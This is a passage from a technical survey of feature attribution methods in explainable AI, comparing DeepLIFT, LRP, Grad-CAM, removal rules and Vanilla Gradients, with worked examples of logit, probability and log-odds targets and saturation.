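| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1, −0.5) | (1.5, −1) |
| LRP, with no share for constants | (1, −0.5) | (1.5, −1) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |

In version 1, the input to the only ReLU rises by 1, from −0.5 at the baseline to 0.5 at (1, 1), while its output rises by 0.5. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. In version 2, the inner ReLU reduces the contribution of x₁ to 1.5. The outer ReLU's output then rises by exactly as much as its input, so DeepLIFT does not halve the contributions there. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, so DeepLIFT is complete for both versions even though it is not implementation invariant.

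Guided Backpropagation differs for another reason. Version 2 passes x₂ through its own ReLU, where the gradient is −1, and the method discards this negative gradient. The explanation therefore loses the evidence against a high lead because of a ReLU that has no effect on the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that DeepLIFT and LRP fail because ratios of finite changes do not in general obey the chain rule. But their formula has only one intermediate quantity, so the middle terms cancel and the ratios do multiply correctly. The problem arises when a unit combines several features, as the outer ReLU does here.

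Sarpong and Commey are less consistent about these methods. In one table they mark DeepLIFT as invariant under the Rescale rule and LRP as invariant under its standard rules, but in another they mark both as only conditionally invariant. The conditional mark is correct, because the example above produces different scores with only the Rescale rule and two ReLUs. For LRP, they mention the absence of added constants as a condition. Without the 0.5, LRP and DeepLIFT would both give (2, −1) for either version, though Guided Backpropagation would still give two different answers.

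Grad-CAM depends more obviously on the network's internals. It applies to image networks whose later layers contain "feature maps", grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. It averages the target's gradient over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero. It then enlarges the resulting coarse grid of scores to the size of the image. The user must choose which layer to use, and two networks with the same outputs can have different feature maps.

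We can partly fit Grad-CAM into the two-argument definition by splitting the network at the chosen layer. The feature maps then become the input, and the target becomes a function of those maps. But the scores apply to locations in a hidden layer rather than to the d features of the original input, and they still depend on which layer we choose.

Whether this dependence is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output should not vary with accidents of training that leave the output unchanged. This is persuasive if the user wants to know which features mattered to the function. A user may instead want to know how a particular network carries out its computation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a separate problem,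 component attribution, which scores neurons, layers or other parts of the model. Two networks that compute the same answer in different ways should often get different component scores. DeepLIFT and LRP scores are harder to interpret because they are presented as a division of credit among input features but partly reflect how the network is built.

### What replaces an absent feature

Removal-based methods can be implementation invariant because they only need to evaluate the target. However, a network with two inputs cannot run on only one, so these methods also need a removal rule, which γ does not include.

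Zero is only one possible replacement, and Sarpong and Commey describe two common alternatives that use data. The interventional rule replaces the absent feature with values from the data, regardless of the features that remain. The conditional rule uses only values that occur together with the remaining features. Suppose half the inputs in the data are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1). The scores for the probability of A at (1, 1) are then:

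| Replacement for an absent feature | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.461 | −0.082 |
| Values from the data, ignoring the other feature | 0.230 | −0.041 |
| Values from the data that occur with the other feature | 0 | 0 |

The interventional rule replaces x₁ with 0 half the time and with 1 the other half, so removing x₁ has half the effect of setting it to 0. Under the conditional rule, x₁ must equal 1 whenever x₂ does, so removing x₁ changes nothing. The same holds for x₂.

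Researchers disagree about which rule to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional rule because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues preferred the conditional rule for risk management because the interventional rule tests the model on inputs that never occur. In the example, it evaluates the classifier at (0, 1) and (1, 0), neither of which is in the data. The conditional rule avoids such inputs, but its scores of zero hide the classifier's strong reliance on x₁. The conditional rule suits a user who wants to know what each feature reveals beyond the others, while the interventional rule suits someone checking what the model does with each feature.

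A removal method also needs a rule for which combinations of features to remove. Zhang and colleagues note that removing features directly can miss interactions between them, which Shapley values capture by including every subset. This takes a lot of computation, since d features have 2^d subsets, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP use a sample of the subsets.

RISE, a method for images, hides random sets of features and scores each feature by averaging the target over the cases in which that feature stayed visible. If every subset of the two features is equally likely and hidden features become zero, x₁ scores about 0.746, the average of 0.705 and 0.787, and x₂ scores about 0.475, the average of 0.705 and 0.245. The score of x₂ is positive even though x₂ lowers the probability of A, because an average of probabilities cannot be negative. A feature with no effect would score 0.518,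 the average over all four subsets, so that figure is a better reference point for these scores than zero.

### Further arguments of φ

A method needs choices besides γ and x^e, such as a removal rule. Sarpong and Commey organise the field around five such choices, which they say every study should report.

| Choice | Question it settles | Place in the two-argument scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Combines γ with a removal rule, which is an extra argument |
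| Reference | What is the explicand compared with? | Extra argument |
| Path | Which inputs lie between the reference and the explicand? | Extra argument |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | Extra argument |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes backwards through the network? | Requires the network itself |

We can build an extra argument, such as a baseline, into φ by fixing its value in advance. Fixing the baseline at zero for every feature gives one map with two arguments, and fixing it at 0.5 gives another. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead write an attribution method as a function of the input, the baseline and the model, which is more informative when the baseline varies between studies. The user also has to supply any average over training data, since neither γ nor x^e contains the data.

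A conservation rule, as used in LRP and DeepLIFT, is harder to add as an extra argument. It specifies how to divide a quantity at each network unit, and γ has no units, so we would have to replace γ with a full description of the network. Sarpong and Commey's general formula reflects this difficulty, although they do not comment on it. It treats a method as a function of the model and the input, with settings for the other four choices, and omits the conservation rule. They attribute disagreements between methods to those four settings, but DeepLIFT gave different scores for two versions of the same function while the reference stayed at (0, 0).

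A different scheme needs fewer choices. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Han and colleagues showing that eight methods each approximate the model near the explicand with a simpler function. The methods include Vanilla Gradients, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and the removal method Occlusion, and they differ only in what counts as near and how they measure approximation error. None of the eight depends on how the network computes its output, since approximating a function requires only its values or gradients. The eight do not include DeepLIFT, LRP, Guided Backpropagation or Grad-CAM.

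Sarpong and Commey's five choices don't include the target. They treat it as given and leave its choice to the first item of their reporting checklist. This is a problem for their principle that a disagreement between two attributions is informative about the model only if both use the same value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. At (1, 1), the scores for the probabilities of A and B have opposite signs even with the same removal rule and reference, because the two targets differ and not because of a conflict in the model. Their procedure for investigating disagreements is safer than the principle because it first checks that both methods explain the same output.

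## Vanilla Gradients, step by step

Vanilla Gradients needs only a target function and an explicand. It uses no baseline, path, removal rule or sample of altered inputs, and it returns the gradient of the target at the explicand:

φ(γ, x^e) = ∇γ(x^e)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, so the score of feature k is the partial derivative ∂γ/∂x_k at x^e.

Lin and colleagues illustrate their definition of an attribution map with this method. Their Example 2.2 takes the probability of the explicand's predicted class as the target, which gives

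φ(γ_{f,x^e}, x^e) = ∇_x f_c(x) at x = x^e, where c = argmax_j f_j(x^e)

Vanilla Gradients treats the fixed class c as a constant during differentiation, so it does not need to differentiate the argmax. Doing so would be useless anyway, since the argmax stays the same until it jumps to another class.

### From the explicand to the scores

Computing the scores takes one forward pass and one backward pass. In the running example, the forward pass computes and stores the logits (3, 2, 0) and the probabilities (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). A has the highest probability, so it is the class c.

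The backward pass starts from only the probability of A, not the other two outputs. It first goes through softmax, where the derivative of p_A is p_A(1 − p_A) with respect to A's logit and −p_A p_k with respect to the logit of another class k. It then goes from the logits to the features, using the classifier's coefficients.

| Logit | Derivative of p_A with respect to the logit | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
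|---|---|---|---|
| z_A | 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208 | 2 | 1 |
| z_B | −0.705 × 0.260 = −0.183 | 0 | 2 |
| z_C | −0.705 × 0.035 = −0.025 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each derivative by the coefficient of x₁ and adding the products gives 2 × 0.208 = 0.416. The same sum for x₂ is 0.208 − 2 × 0.183 = −0.158. Vanilla Gradients therefore returns about (0.416, −0.158). Raising x₁ by 0.01 should raise the probability of A by about 0.0042, and raising x₂ by 0.01 should lower it by about 0.0016.

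These two passes are enough for any number of features, whereas setting each feature to zero in turn takes 150,529 runs of VGG-16 for one photograph. But each backward pass explains only one target, so explaining all 1,000 classes would take 1,000 backward passes. The program also needs access to the network's weights, which a removal method does not need.

### The same computation as a library call

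Captum is a library of explanation methods for PyTorch. In describing it, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, define an attribution method as a map φ from a function and an input to d scores. These are the same two arguments as in Lin and colleagues' definition. Captum's name for Vanilla Gradients is Saliency, and a call for the running example looks like this:

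`Saliency(f).attribute(x_e, target=0, abs=False)`

| Part of the call | Meaning in the notation used here |
|---|---|
| `Saliency` | the attribution map φ |
| `f` | the model |
| `target=0` | the class c, here A, since the program counts from 0 |
| `x_e` | the explicand x^e |

The model and the class number together define the target function γ, which does not appear as a separate item. The user has to run the model beforehand to find out which class it predicts. The call would look the same if f returned logits instead of probabilities, but it would then explain the logit of A and return (2, 1).

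To explain other targets, the user can wrap the model, because Captum accepts "any modification" of it. Xplique, another library, makes the target more explicit. According to its documentation page *Saliency Maps*, the user can supply an "operator", a function that takes the model, the input and the class and returns one number. The default operator returns the model's output for the given class.

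The call ends with `abs=False` because Captum returns absolute values by default. In the running example, these would be (0.416, 0.158), which would make x₂ look like evidence for A when it is evidence against it.

### Where the method came from

Scoring features by derivatives is older than deep learning. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) traces the practice, under the name sensitivity analysis, to work from 1995 and 2003. It uses the squared partial derivative as each feature's score.

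Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, applied the gradient to single predictions of a classifier. For an input x₀ with predicted class g(x₀), their "explanation vector" is

ζ(x₀) = ∇_x P(Y ≠ g(x₀) | x) at x = x₀

Here Y is the true class, so ζ is the gradient of the probability that the input does not belong to the class predicted at x₀. The probabilities of belonging and not belonging add up to one, so ζ is the gradient in Lin and colleagues' example with its sign reversed. In the running example, ζ is (−0.416, 0.158). A positive entry means that raising the feature makes the predicted class less likely, and the vector points in the direction in which that class's probability falls fastest. The class predicted at x₀ stays fixed during differentiation, as in Lin and colleagues' definition thirteen years later.

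This first definition is for an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities. For a trained two-class model, Baehrens and colleagues use the gradient of the model's probability for the positive class, whichever class the model predicts. The two definitions therefore give gradients that agree for inputs predicted negative and have opposite signs for inputs predicted positive.

Baehrens and colleagues tested the second definition on 6,512 compounds, with a model that predicted whether each one causes mutations in DNA. The features were counts of 142 molecular fragments. When they ranked the fragments by average gradient over the 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten fragments that chemists knew to be harmful came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five fragments known to counteract such harm had a mean rank of 138. The tenth harmful fragment ranked 81st, but very few compounds in the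 data contained it.

The gradients also showed an exception that is lost in the averages. Epoxides, one of the harmful groups, had gradients just below zero in almost all steroids but positive gradients in almost all other compounds. Pharmacologists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides. These results are encouraging for both the model and the method, but they test the two together, so if a fragment had received the wrong sign, the comparison with chemistry would not have shown whether the model or the explanation was at fault.

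Most software cites the version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The paper uses a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It takes the gradient of a class's logit instead of its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

Their justification starts from a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. (The expression w·x means the sum of each weight times its feature.) A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x^e a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

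γ(x) ≈ γ(x^e) + w·(x − x^e), where w = ∇γ(x^e)

The weights of this approximation are the components of the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues also interpret a large derivative for a pixel to mean that a small change to that pixel has a large effect on the score.

The approximation can quickly become inaccurate away from the explicand. When x₂ rises from 1 to 2, it gives 0.547 for the probability of A, but the true value is 0.495. When x₁ rises from 1 to 2, it gives 1.121, which is impossible for a probability, and the true value is 0.947.

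Simonyan and colleagues needed one number per pixel to draw a heat map, but a colour pixel has three features (its red, green and blue values). They took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three. If a pixel's derivatives are 3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, the pixel gets a 3 on the map, even though increasing all three values equally would leave the score almost unchanged.

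"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, without training on their positions. A separate algorithm treated pixels above the 95th percentile of the map as samples of the object and pixels below the 30th as samples of the background, and extended both regions to areas of similar colour. A box was then drawn around the largest connected piece of the object. This was repeated for the five most probable classes, and an image counted as an error if none of the five attempts was right.

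The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which did learn from marked positions. The same group's entry in the previous year, which also learned from them, had an error rate of 50.0%. The result shows that the gradients contain a good deal of information about where objects are, although the colour algorithm also contributed. It is weaker evidence that the maps explain the network. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would highlight the water and do badly at locating boats.

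The terminology is still inconsistent. "Saliency", "sensitivity" and "explanation vector" can all mean the plain gradient, with or without its sign. Conversely, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "vanilla gradients" more broadly than Lin and colleagues do, for a whole family of methods that includes Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

### What changes the scores and what does not

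Vanilla Gradients is linear in the target, because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. At (1, 1), the gradients of the three probabilities are:

| Target | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.416 | −0.158 |
| Probability of B | −0.366 | 0.201 |
| Probability of C | −0.050 | −0.043 |
| Probability of A or B | 0.050 | 0.043 |

The last row is the sum of the first two. If the signs are dropped, the sum no longer holds, as with the scores from setting features to zero. The scores for A and B then add up to about 0.78 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂, instead of 0.050 and 0.043.

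Taking absolute values also makes opposite targets indistinguishable. The probability of A and the probability of not being in A have gradients that differ only in sign, so Baehrens and colleagues' target and Lin and colleagues' target give the same map without the signs. Squaring also removes the signs, and it exaggerates the differences in size between scores. The score of x₁ is 2.6 times as large as that of x₂ in absolute value, but about 7 times as large after squaring.

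Adding a constant to the target changes none of the scores. Vanilla Gradients therefore gives the same scores whether we ask why the probability of A is 0.705 or why it is 0.372 above its value at the baseline (0, 0).

Shifting the scale of a feature doesn't change its gradient either. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for recognising handwritten digits, one with brightness values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The plain gradients of the two networks are identical. Scores obtained by setting features to zero can change, however. If we record x₁ as its difference from 1, the explicand becomes (0, 1), and setting x₁ to zero changes nothing, so its score falls from 0.461 to 0.

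A feature's score does depend on its units. If we record x₁ in hundredths, so that 1 becomes 100, a step of one unit is a hundred times smaller and the score of x₁ drops from 0.416 to 0.00416. The score of x₂ is then 38 times as large as that of x₁ in absolute value, although the classifier's output for every input is unchanged. The change of units does not affect scores obtained by setting features to zero, because zero is still zero in the new units.

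Gradients suit images partly because pixels share a unit. A table with income in dollars and age in years has no common unit. Baehrens and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation in the training data, so each score gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation step. This makes features comparable, but the scores then depend on which data the analyst used.

Finally, the scores depend only on how γ behaves in an arbitrarily small region around x^e. Baehrens and colleagues give an example where this is a problem. Points lie in three clusters from left to right, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the other two, so the horizontal coordinate alone decides the class. But the probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero and both coordinates score zero.

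At such points, they suggest using second derivatives, which describe how the target curves. The curvature is strongest in the horizontal direction. This direction has no sign, because moving either left or right lowers the probability. Where the probability is flat, the second derivatives are also zero, so this remedy fails.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how much the target changes when a feature changes slightly. Many people who ask which features mattered instead want to know each feature's contribution, which is how much of the target's value it accounts for. In the earlier model of house prices, Vanilla Gradients gives the garage feature a score of 20,000 for every house, even one without a garage. Adding a garage would change that house's price, but the feature contributes nothing to its current price.

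For the same reason, the method is not complete. At (1, 1) the scores add up to 0.257, but the probability of A is 0.705 and its rise from the baseline is 0.372. In the Taylor expansion, written as w·x + b, w·x is 0.257 and b is 0.448, and the method assigns b to no feature. Squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, and *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* points out that this total has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for a class.

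A common adjustment, Gradient × Input, multiplies each derivative by its feature's value. In a linear model, the product is the feature's total contribution, so a house with no garage gets a garage score of zero.

Some researchers therefore do not count Vanilla Gradients as attribution. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat sensitivity and attribution as separate families. They trained a network to forecast the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model related to weather, and explained one output variable at a time. They knew the system's equations, so they could calculate separate reference answers for each family. They conclude that the families measure different things and do not approximate a single true explanation. The families differed most clearly in the sign of their scores, which a typical summary plot hides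 by showing absolute values.

Vanilla Gradients qualifies as local feature attribution under Lin and colleagues' definition, which describes the scores only as reflecting "importance", a word that covers both sensitivity and contribution. Sensitivity is more useful to someone who plans to change the input. Baehrens and colleagues had in mind chemists who modify a promising compound to make it safer. For them, the gradient indicates which changes to try first, including changes to several features at once. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan is more likely to be asking about contribution.

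Vanilla Gradients has no reference distribution, so it does not fit Sarpong and Commey's claim that all gradient-based methods compute associations relative to a chosen one. Its scores describe how the output changes when someone changes a number in the model's input. They do not show what would happen if an applicant's income really rose, because other features, such as savings, might change too.

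### Models without a useful gradient

The method requires γ to have a gradient at the explicand, but many modern networks are not differentiable everywhere. The graph of a ReLU, for instance, has a corner at zero. With x₂ fixed at 1, the target ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) from the comparison of DeepLIFT and related methods has a corner at x₁ = 0.75. Its slope with respect to x₁ is 0 to the left of the corner and 2 to the right. Simonyan and colleagues' program passes the gradient back only where the input to the ReLU is positive, so it returns 0 at the corner.

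An explicand seldom lies exactly on a corner, but a large network has many corners, and the gradient can jump between two almost identical inputs. In this example, the scores are (2, −1) at (0.76, 1) and (0, 0) at (0.74, 1), although the target changes only from 0.02 to 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many nearby inputs to reduce such jumps.

Text raises a different problem because a word can't be changed by a small amount. A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and this lookup has no derivative. As Miglani and colleagues explain, Captum takes the gradient with respect to those numbers and combines the results into one score per fragment.

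Tree ensembles are the hardest case for Vanilla Gradients. A decision tree compares features with thresholds and returns the same value for all inputs that end up in the same leaf. An ensemble such as XGBoost adds up many trees, so its output is also constant within regions of the input space and jumps between them. The derivative is zero inside each region and does not exist at the jumps. Vanilla Gradients would therefore give every feature a score of zero for almost every input, however much the model relied on that feature.

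Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, nevertheless report gradient scores for an XGBoost model. The model looks for malicious circuits hidden in computer chips and uses five features of each logic gate, such as the number of inputs two levels upstream and the distance to the nearest output of the chip. They raised each feature by 0.01, divided the change in the predicted probability by 0.01 and cited Simonyan and colleagues for the technique. This calculation is a finite difference:

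g_k = [γ(x^e with feature k raised by 0.01) − γ(x^e)] / 0.01

For a smooth target, the finite difference with a step of 0.01 is close to the derivative. In the running example it gives 0.414 for x₁, where the true derivative is 0.416. For a piecewise-constant target, it is 100 times the height of any jump within the next 0.01, and 0 if there is no jump. Suppose the probability jumps by 0.2 when a feature passes 3.5. At 3.495 the score is 20, but with a step of 0.001 it would be 0. At 3 the score is 0 with either step.

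The features in this study are counts and distances in whole numbers. Training on such data would not normally place a tree's threshold between 3 and 3.01, so a step of 0.01 should usually cross no threshold. A step of 1 would make more sense, since it measures the effect of one more input or level. It would still measure only the effect of an increase, so the attribution for a gate with a value of 4 would not reflect that the gate had already passed the threshold at 3.5.

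Whitten and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are sensitive to the step size. They correctly describe the gradient as well defined within each region where the model's output is constant, but it is zero there. The method needed six evaluations of the model and took 0.16 milliseconds per gate, compared with 1.10 milliseconds for SHAP. They conclude that it matches SHAP's ranking of the features, but in their comparison the top feature is the distance to an output for SHAP and the number of upstream inputs for the gradient.

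Baehrens and colleagues had handled the same difficulty by replacing the model. One of their classifiers assigned a flower to a species by a vote among the four most similar flowers in the training data, which also produces a staircase. They built a smooth substitute in which every training example adds a bell-shaped bump to the class the classifier gives it. The probability of a class is its share of the bumps' total height. They chose the bump width that made the substitute's predictions match the classifier's most often, then took the gradient of the substitute.

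When the task was to tell one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others, the explanations sensibly indicated that *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones. For handwritten digits, the substitute's label differed from the original classifier's on only 2% of the test images. But the substitute copies only the predicted labels, so two classifiers that always predict the same label get identical explanations, even if one is nearly certain where the other is close to a tie.

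## Explaining a logit, a probability or a difference between classes

In the running example, Vanilla Gradients gives x₂ a score of 1 if the target is the logit of A and −0.158 if the target is the probability of A. Both targets are common. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit, while Lin and colleagues' example uses the probability. Gradients of probabilities shrink when the model is confident, and gradients of logits can change even when every prediction stays the same.

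### How the gradients are related

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_c = z_c − log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_C))

The gradient of the first term is ∇z_c. By the chain rule, the gradient of the second is Σ_j p_j ∇z_j, the average of all the logits' gradients weighted by the class probabilities. Therefore

∇ log p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

The derivative of log p is 1/p, so multiplying by p_c gives the gradient of the probability:

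∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j)

In the running example, the gradients of the three logits are (2, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Their weighted average at (1, 1) is about (1.411, 1.224).

| Target | Calculation | Gradient at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | coefficients of z_A | (2, 1) |
| Log-probability of A | (2, 1) − (1.411, 1.224) | (0.589, −0.224) |
| Probability of A | 0.705 × (0.589, −0.224) | (0.416, −0.158) |

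The score of x₂ changes sign because x₂ raises the logit of B twice as fast as the logit of A. The probability of A increases only if A's logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. For x₂, A's logit rises at a rate of 1, while the average rises at a rate of 1.224.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, rearranges the formula into a sum of comparisons between class c and each of its rivals:

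∇p_c = p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

Cai derives this for Grad-CAM heat maps, but it also holds for plain gradients. Comparing A with B gives (2, −1), and comparing A with C gives (2, 1), so increasing x₂ lowers A relative to B and raises it relative to C. B is about seven times as probable as C, so the comparison with B outweighs the other and the gradient for x₂ is negative.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a feature raises every logit at the same rate K. The feature's score is K, which can be any size, if the target is a logit, but zero if the target is a probability, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a classifier of bird species, feathers might be such a feature, since they could raise the logit of every species without helping to tell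 one from another.

### Targets that differ only in scale

Suppose we replace a target γ with h(γ), where h is a function with a positive slope everywhere. By the chain rule,

∇h(γ) = h′(γ) ∇γ

At the explicand, h′(γ) is a single positive number that multiplies every feature's score, so the signs, ranking and ratios of the scores stay the same.

The logarithm is one such function, and the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), is another. The gradient of the log-odds is ∇p_c divided by p_c(1 − p_c), which at (1, 1) is (2, −0.762). For the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds, the score of x₁ is positive and about 2.6 times as large in magnitude as the negative score of x₂. The logit of A is not a function of A's probability alone, because that probability also depends on the other logits.

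Some two-class models are an exception because they have a single output z and calculate the probability of the positive class as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This makes z the log-odds, so its gradient has the same direction as the gradient of the probability. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, show that this single logit plays the same role as the difference between the two logits of a softmax classifier.

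A common factor makes no difference within one explanation, but it matters when we combine several explanations. Lerma and Lucas compared heat maps for probabilities and log-probabilities. They could barely see a difference with Grad-CAM, as the formula predicts, because rescaling a heat map removes a constant factor. They did see a difference with RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of inputs, because each input has its own factor.

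The same issue arises in *data* attribution, which scores training documents instead of input features. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares two losses for language models, cross-entropy and the negative log-odds. The gradient of cross-entropy is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, where p is the probability of the correct token. Tokens the model predicts confidently therefore contribute very little under cross-entropy, and the log-odds can preserve their contribution.

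### Confident predictions

The input (5, 5) has logits (15, 10, 0), and the probability of A is 0.993. The gradient of that probability is about (0.0133, −0.0066), so the score of x₁ is roughly a thirtieth of what it was at (1, 1). Yet x₁ still matters a great deal to the prediction, since setting it to zero would reduce the probability of A from 0.993 to 0.007.

This is saturation. Softmax flattens out as a probability approaches 0 or 1, and the factor p(1 − p) measures how steep it still is. The factor is 0.25 when p is one half, but only 0.0066 at (5, 5). The targets differ in where they saturate:

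| Target | Gradient at (5, 5) | Where softmax makes it flat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | (0.0133, −0.0066) | near 0 and near 1 |
| Log-probability of A | (0.0134, −0.0067) | near 1 |
| Log-odds of A | (2.000, −1.000) | nowhere |
| Logit of A | (2, 1) | nowhere |

Small scores don't distort a single heat map if the program rescales them accurately, but rounding can prevent that. Cai gives the example of a photograph that ResNet-18, an image classifier, labels "axolotl" with a probability greater than 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM failed to highlight the animal when the target was the probability, but succeeded when it was the logit. Neural networks commonly store numbers to about seven significant digits, which would round this probability to exactly 1 and make 1 − p zero.

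Recent work often cites saturation as the reason for explaining logits. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classification when some types of input are missing, uses the logit of the predicted class instead of its negative log-likelihood because the latter could underestimate informative parts of the input. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which scores the components of a language model, also explains logits. It cites both saturation and the risk that an error in passing relevance back through the final softmax would spread through the whole network.

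These are good reasons to avoid the probability, but not to prefer the logit to the log-odds. A program can calculate the log-odds directly from the logits, as z_c minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(z_k) over the other classes. This avoids the flat region and the subtraction 1 − p, while still taking the other classes into account. Neither the logit nor the log-odds helps when units inside the network are saturated.

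### Changing the logits without changing the predictions

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding a quantity that depends on the input. Adding −2x₁ + 3x₂ to every logit of the small classifier gives

z_A = 4x₂
z_B = −2x₁ + 5x₂
z_C = −2x₁ + 3x₂

At (1, 1) the logits are now (4, 3, 1) instead of (3, 2, 0), but the probabilities are unchanged, as they are at every other input. The gradient of A's logit has changed from (2, 1) to (0, 4), so x₁ was the more important feature and is now irrelevant. Setting each feature to zero and recording the change in A's logit gives the same two pairs of scores, so the problem is not limited to gradients. By choosing what quantity to add, we could give x₁ and x₂ any scores we liked.

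Using an implementation-invariant method doesn't prevent this. The two classifiers compute the same probabilities but different logits, so a target that returns A's logit is a different function in each.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this argument to conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. But if the gradients of logits can be arbitrary, it is unclear why they so often highlight recognisable objects in ordinary networks.

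Their answer starts by treating the logits as a model of the images themselves. They define the joint probability density of an input x and a class i as

p(x, i) = e^(z_i(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Dividing p(x, i) by the sum of p(x, j) over all classes gives the probability of class i for the input x, and the result is exactly softmax. The classifier thus contains an implicit model of what inputs from each class look like. The gradient of a logit is then the gradient of log p(x | i), the log-density of inputs within class i.

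On this reading, the scores (2, 1) mean that raising either feature makes the input more typical of class A. Raising x₂ also makes the input more typical of class B, and by a larger amount, so the probability of A falls. The scores are correct, but they don't show this effect on the classifier's choice between classes.

Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that logit gradients look sensible when the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second added score matching, which brings the implicit model closer to the data distribution, and the third used a reversed form of score matching to move it further away. The fourth penalised large gradients. They then generated images by repeatedly changing an input to raise a class's logit,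 and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on real test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Next, they tested the gradients as explanations. They replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant with the image's average pixel value, and measured how well the network still classified the images. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty did best, and the one with reversed score matching did worst. A network that tolerates altered images could do well on this test even with poor explanations, so they also used all four sets of gradients to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. That network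 classified the images better when the pixels were chosen with gradients from the score-matching or gradient-penalty network than with its own gradients.

That last result makes it harder to read a logit's gradient as an explanation of one network, and it fits the idea that the gradients largely reflect the structure of the images. The evidence for the density explanation is weaker. The penalty on large gradients isn't designed to model images, yet it did better than score matching on the generated images, so smoother gradients may account for both improvements. Srinivas and Fleuret also say they cannot explain why ordinary training would align the implicit model with the data.

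They advise against using logit gradients to interpret models, but don't claim that the alternative is safe. Adding a very fast, very small wave to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. Two models with nearly identical predictions can therefore have very different gradients for any target. Logit gradients, unlike the alternative, can differ even when the predictions are exactly the same.

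Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied the shift to VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activity at the top left position of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM's heat map for the football logit moved from the ball to the top left corner. The heat map for the "maze" logit was in the same corner, and the same thing happened with a photograph of a dog. The heat maps for probabilities didn't change.

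Further training would not repair the altered network, because the added quantity doesn't affect the loss. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could tamper with a published model in this way to undermine confidence in it, and that users would find it hard to notice. Their proof of concept uses a deliberate change and a few images, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces shifts large enough to mislead people, though they think this is conceivable.

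### What logits are good for

Simonyan and colleagues used logits because a probability can rise when other classes' scores fall, but they gave this reason when describing a different technique, class visualisation. It generates an image by starting with a blank one and adjusting it to raise the score of a chosen class. They also tried using the probability and found the images less distinct.

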